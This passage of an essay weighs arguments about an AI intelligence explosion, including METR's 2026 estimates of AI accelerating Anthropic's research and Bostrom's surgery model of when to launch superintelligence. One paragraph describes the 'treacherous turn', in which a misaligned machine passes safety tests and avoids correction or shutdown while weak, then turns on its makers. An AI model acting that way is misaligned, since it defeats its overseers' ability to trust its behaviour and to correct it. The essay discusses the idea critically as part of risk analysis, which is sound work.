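| Rises with the square root of intelligence | 1.8 | 2.9 | 20 |
| Rises in step with intelligence | 1.7 | 2.4 | 8 |

If recalcitrance fell as intelligence rose, growth would be faster than exponential.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, based his objection on the bottom row. He thought recalcitrance might well rise, since a system would find the easy improvements first and then search longer for each new one. To test this, he looked at prediction, a skill that almost any intelligent system needs. A system that learns from evidence can predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or getting better data. Its calculations can be no better than perfectly accurate, and its hardware limits their speed. Benthall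 also held that it cannot intelligently choose its own starting assumptions, because any good reason to change them would have to come from data. It can still improve by getting better data, but it cannot do that just by rewriting its own code.

Benthall is probably right that a program with no new hardware or data would soon run out of improvements. But an AI company constantly buys chips and collects data, and a system that helps design its successor can pass on what it has learned as better starting assumptions. Even if improvement has a limit, that limit could be far away. Benthall himself did not consider the argument decisive.

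He also noted that Bostrom gives no unit for intelligence, which affects both sides. The logarithm of a quantity that doubles every year rises by a constant amount each year, so "linear growth" is reassuring only on a scale that tracks what the machine can do. Even the eightfold growth in the bottom row could be far too much if a machine twice as capable as people could already overpower them.

### The bomb whose physics people knew

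Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and critic of the technology industry, began his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* with the story of a real bomb. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether it might set the atmosphere on fire. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, and each fusion might heat the air enough to cause more. The physicists calculated that the margin of safety was satisfactory, and they trusted the result because they understood the laws involved fairly well.

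Nobody can do this calculation for machine intelligence. Cegłowski said that the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart, and that nobody knew how to find out. Nobody has measured the quantities in Bostrom's formula either, which counts against certainty that an explosion will follow but doesn't support certainty that it won't. The physicists went ahead because they had calculated a margin of safety, and AI developers have no such calculation to rely on.

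Even with good physics, American scientists badly underestimated a hydrogen bomb test in 1954. They expected Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, and it yielded 15 because a form of lithium they had treated as inert took part in the reaction. The contrast with the atomic bomb therefore supports caution more than disbelief. A sceptic can still reasonably say that people cannot demand a safety calculation for every catastrophe someone imagines. The physicists who did such a calculation had a particular reaction in mind, and the equivalent for AI is machines that speed up the improvement of machines.

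### Normal technology and faster research

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known current case against there being a bomb in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did and to spread about as gradually. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, because their owners had to rearrange buildings and working methods first. People adopt new software even more slowly where mistakes can kill, as in medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that high intelligence would by itself give a machine power over people, who can restrict its access, monitor it and build in ways to shut it off.

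Their argument is persuasive for hospitals and factories but weaker for AI laboratories, which can adopt a new model the day they finish it, need no regulator's approval to use it, and employ people who know how it works. These laboratories are also where machines would be most likely to start speeding up their own improvement.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying this at Anthropic in 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4 times.

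Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace takes so much help. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Models improve partly because companies use more computing power to train them and partly because researchers find better methods. If each normally contributes half of the progress, and computing grows no faster than before, better methods have to arrive three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, finding methods three times as fast takes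 nine times the labour. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by about ten.

Cotra adds that each new method is harder to find than the last, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace. This is rising recalcitrance, the main point of Benthall's objection. She still thinks the acceleration could reinforce itself, because the help may grow faster than the difficulty. She writes that naively extrapolating this process leads to superintelligence within a year.

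Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less of the acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, but Tadepalli is writing about the computing power that researchers use for experiments. In the model he uses, making researchers five times as productive speeds up progress in methods about 2.4 times if their computing power for experiments stays the same, and five times if it also grows fivefold. A company with such productive researchers would have good reason to buy them more computing power, and once Tadepalli allows for this, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Progress is just as fast on his account, but if progress needs that many chips, better software alone cannot sustain an intelligence explosion, and the supply of chips would slow it down.

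An older possible cause is the first reasoning models, which appeared in 2024 and work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on several measures that seems to have begun with these models. Progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

METR's estimate is still good evidence for the ticking. If a dangerous capability was ten years away at the old pace, it is five years away at twice that pace. Some companies now try to define in advance what would count as a warning, as the participant who answered Ng had suggested. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress at twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much. The company meets it if it observes or expects such progress and AI is a plausible cause. In early November Anthropic said in a securities filing that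 it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra judged from METR's report that it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

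Whether an explosion follows depends on whether the pace keeps doubling. If it does, Bostrom's metaphor is apt. If it has doubled once and now stays there, rising difficulty is cancelling out the growing help from AI, as in the bottom row of the table. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers saw signs that it soon might. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. One year of faster progress fits either course, since the rows of the table differ little after a year. The rows are easier to tell apart after two years, but by then the system in the top row is four times as intelligent as when it started.

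## Bostrom's later comparison with risky surgery

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Without a bypass, a patient with advanced coronary artery disease can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing chance of dying on any given day. The operation carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. Faster progress, which is bad for children holding a bomb, may be good for this patient.

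Bostrom offers the surgery comparison as a replacement for Russian roulette, to which other writers had compared the development of AI. He argues that someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, whereas people who decline superintelligence still face death from disease, ageing and other causes, which kill about 170,000 people every day. In response to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he says one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. In a footnote, he cites *Superintelligence* on what such a machine could do for medicine.

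### Why a 97% risk could still lengthen lives

In his simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never launch it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that constant rate a person would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

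(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the 1,400 would become 60 and the limit would fall to about 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would rise to 67%.

The 97% limit depends on counting a year in the distant future as much as next year. Someone who discounts future years at 3% a year, a rate Bostrom uses in later models, would value the 40 years at about 18 and the 1,400 at about 33, which lowers the limit to 44%. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or ends it immediately, so most people do not value years of life in proportion to their number. When he allows for this in further models, the best policy is somewhat more cautious.

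In these models, x is the chance that people die, which may be lower than the chance that the machine has the wrong goals. Bostrom thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. He suggests that, on the model's assumptions, the tolerable chance of misalignment could plausibly be as high as 100%.

### How long to wait

A patient may postpone an operation if surgeons are getting better at it. Bostrom therefore models the risk of a launch as falling by a fixed fraction each year as safety research advances, while people continue to die at a rate of 2.5% a year.

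Suppose the risk that a launch kills everyone is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers it by five percentage points. Each person also has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, but only half of that counts against waiting, because an immediate launch would have killed them anyway half the time. Waiting is therefore better, since the five-point gain exceeds the 1.25-point loss. After about nine years the risk is down to 19%, and the gain and loss from waiting another year are both about two points. Launching then gives a life expectancy of roughly 910 years, compared with 700 for launching today.

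In general, the best waiting time is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk today, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. If the formula gives a negative number, the best time is now. It gives these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
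| 0.1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 2% | Launch now | Launch now | 20 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The optimal wait is longest when the initial risk is high and safety improves at a moderate rate. Waiting is pointless if safety improves very slowly, and soon becomes unnecessary if it improves very quickly.

If waiting is worthwhile at all, the risk at launch is (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), whatever the risk is today. With progress of 10% a year, it is 19%, slightly higher than the one-in-six risk of a single trigger pull in Russian roulette.

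The model probably overestimates the number of deaths during a short delay. Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population, less than a third of the rate he assumes. Most deaths come in old age, so an average of 40 remaining years does not mean that one person in 40 dies next year. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but at 1% a year, waiting would be best in the model until the risk had fallen to 8%. Starting from 50%, that takes 17 years instead of nine.

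Better medicine would also justify a longer wait. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. They could then spend 50 years on safety research with less risk of death than ten years of waiting would carry today. A heart patient who hears of a good new drug has a similar reason to put off surgery.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

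Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent. Researchers now have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have the more capable system, they can examine it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work. He assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, then much slower progress as the easier problems run out.

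The best time to pause is therefore after developers have such a system and before they deploy it widely. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years. It can make sense to hurry beforehand, so that researchers reach the productive stage sooner and fewer people die in the meantime. He summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case where developers would otherwise need five years to build the system, the best time to launch is after only 1.3 years.

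He also considers what developers should do when they don't know how risky the system is. They start with seven equally likely levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. A system with a risk of 20% fails a test 20% of the time, and one with a risk of 95% nearly always fails. A single pass therefore lowers the estimated risk from 50% to about 20%, before any further safety work. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing.

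This assumes that dangerous systems tend to fail the tests. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned of a "treacherous turn", in which a machine with bad goals behaves well while it is weak, so that its makers don't correct it or switch it off, and turns on them once it is strong enough. Such a machine would try to pass, and the better it was at this, the weaker a pass would be as evidence of safety. Researchers who could read a system's goals from its internal workings would not have to rely on its behaviour, but if they can't, the months in harbour may be worth much less than Bostrom assumes.

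A pause also requires someone who is able to stop. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, since this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he says that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a few months. A two-year pause would therefore require competitors to agree. He suggests that if the United States and China were level, they might both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest computing centres were idle.

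Bostrom is wary of longer or earlier pauses. If people pause too soon and nothing happens, they may refuse to pause again when it would help. A ban that exempts national security could move the work to the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, progress afterwards could be sudden and more dangerous. A temporary ban might also become permanent, as people delay the launch each time the date arrives. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. In 2014 he had described voters who would postpone an intelligence explosion every year for a similar reason.

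Dario Amodei shares many of Bostrom's hopes but wants to slow down earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He nevertheless argues that developers must improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. On Bostrom's assumptions, a year of slower progress now would improve safety less than a year's pause in harbour. Amodei's course is still better if competition would prevent anyone from pausing there.

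### The same argument in 2014

For more than twenty years, Bostrom has been asking whether to hurry the development of superintelligence. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he discussed the costs and benefits of speeding it up or slowing it down. In *Astronomical Waste*, also from 2003, he argued that from an impersonal perspective even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk.

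Chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* outlines the case for speed (pp. 245–246). If the intelligence explosion goes well, a superintelligence could restore people still living to youthful health and extend their lives indefinitely. From a person-affecting perspective, Bostrom therefore favoured faster progress in computer hardware and whole brain emulation. He thought the better chance that people now alive would live to see the explosion probably outweighed the added existential risk.

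Bostrom wrote the book's closing page from an impersonal perspective, but his 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes a person-affecting one and leaves the impersonal perspective for later work. When he posted the paper on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, he added that this later work might never get done. He also advised readers not to fixate on the numbers, and he wrote in the paper that its analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

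The surgery image does not imply that Bostrom now thinks superintelligence is safe. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, says that Bostrom has not retreated from his view that building superintelligence too early could well cause human extinction. Häggström considers the paper's conclusion accelerationist. Bostrom reaches that conclusion by weighing very large gains against the risk of extinction, and Häggström agrees that one should weigh both.

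### The patient and the children

The two images differ first in what happens if nobody acts. Children who leave the bomb alone are safe, but a patient who refuses surgery dies. The surgery image fits individuals, all of whom will die without some new treatment. It fits humanity less well, because humanity has outlived every previous generation and has no comparable illness. Bostrom replies that other technologies also threaten human survival and that this danger seems likely to grow. But his figure of 40 years comes from ordinary mortality, which a civilisation can survive indefinitely.

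The surgery image also includes a benefit, which the bomb image lacks. In 2014 Bostrom had to add a second comparison, with an exam, to include one. With the surgery image he can explain why a sensible and well-informed person might want to go ahead, which he couldn't do with the image of a "little idiot" with a finger on the button.

The bomb is the better image of how many people are deciding. A patient can choose a date and keep to it, while each of the children has a trigger. Bostrom admits that his models treat the launch date as something that somebody can set, when nobody has full control over it. Surgeons can also learn from a failed operation and do better with the next patient, but nobody would be left to try again if superintelligence killed everyone.

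Even a world government would have to choose one date for patients with very different needs. If safety improves by 10% a year, then under the waiting formula someone with five years left should accept a 65% risk, while someone with 70 years left should wait until the risk falls to 11%. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict, saying that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch and that giving their interests extra weight would bring the best date forward. A healthy child would then face a large risk for the sake of other people's treatment.

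The surgery comparison makes consent important. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines being in a taxi with two close relatives as a bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Häggström says any sane passenger would refuse. Bostrom could answer that five minutes is a trivial gain, and that a passenger on the way to life-saving surgery might accept the risk. But that passenger would still expect the driver to ask first, and an AI company that launches a superintelligence has not asked the eight billion people it puts at risk.

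A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* similarly complained that a social planner decides when to operate by adding up years of healthy life, without considering the patient's own preferences. People may want their children to be happy, the world not to end, or to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance was correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thought it might be one group in a "moral parliament", in which several moral views share influence over a decision, and so worth examining separately.

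Another commenter objected that the choice of perspective settles the answer in advance, and that people do care whether humanity has a future. Bostrom answered that governments spend much more on present citizens than on future generations, so the person-affecting view describes their behaviour less badly than an impersonal one. The commenter replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

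How much this matters depends on how strongly people care about humanity's survival. Suppose that humanity would survive without superintelligence, and that each person values its survival as much as h extra years of their own life. Launching is then better only if (1 − x)(1,400 + h) exceeds 40 + h. If h is 40, the limit on x falls only from 97% to 94%. It falls to 49% if h is 1,400, and to 1% if h is about 135,000. A mild concern for the future therefore changes Bostrom's result little, but an impersonal perspective overturns it, because the people who might live in the future could vastly outnumber those alive now.

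A reader on LessWrong raised a further objection, based on a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, it would be acceptable under the simplest model to kill 97% of humanity for certain to give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find this horrifying, yet it is arguably better than a 97% chance of killing everyone, since the survivors could have descendants. The reader concluded that anyone who rejects the certain killing should also reject the gamble.

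Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models include some of the factors it omits. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

The first reply is fair, but in the later models, too, the best choice can carry a large risk. If the danger starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the basic waiting model is after about nine years, when the risk is 32%. Bostrom's distinction between killing people and allowing progress might excuse a bystander, but it is a weaker excuse for the developers, who would be launching a machine that they believed had nearly a one in three chance of killing everyone.
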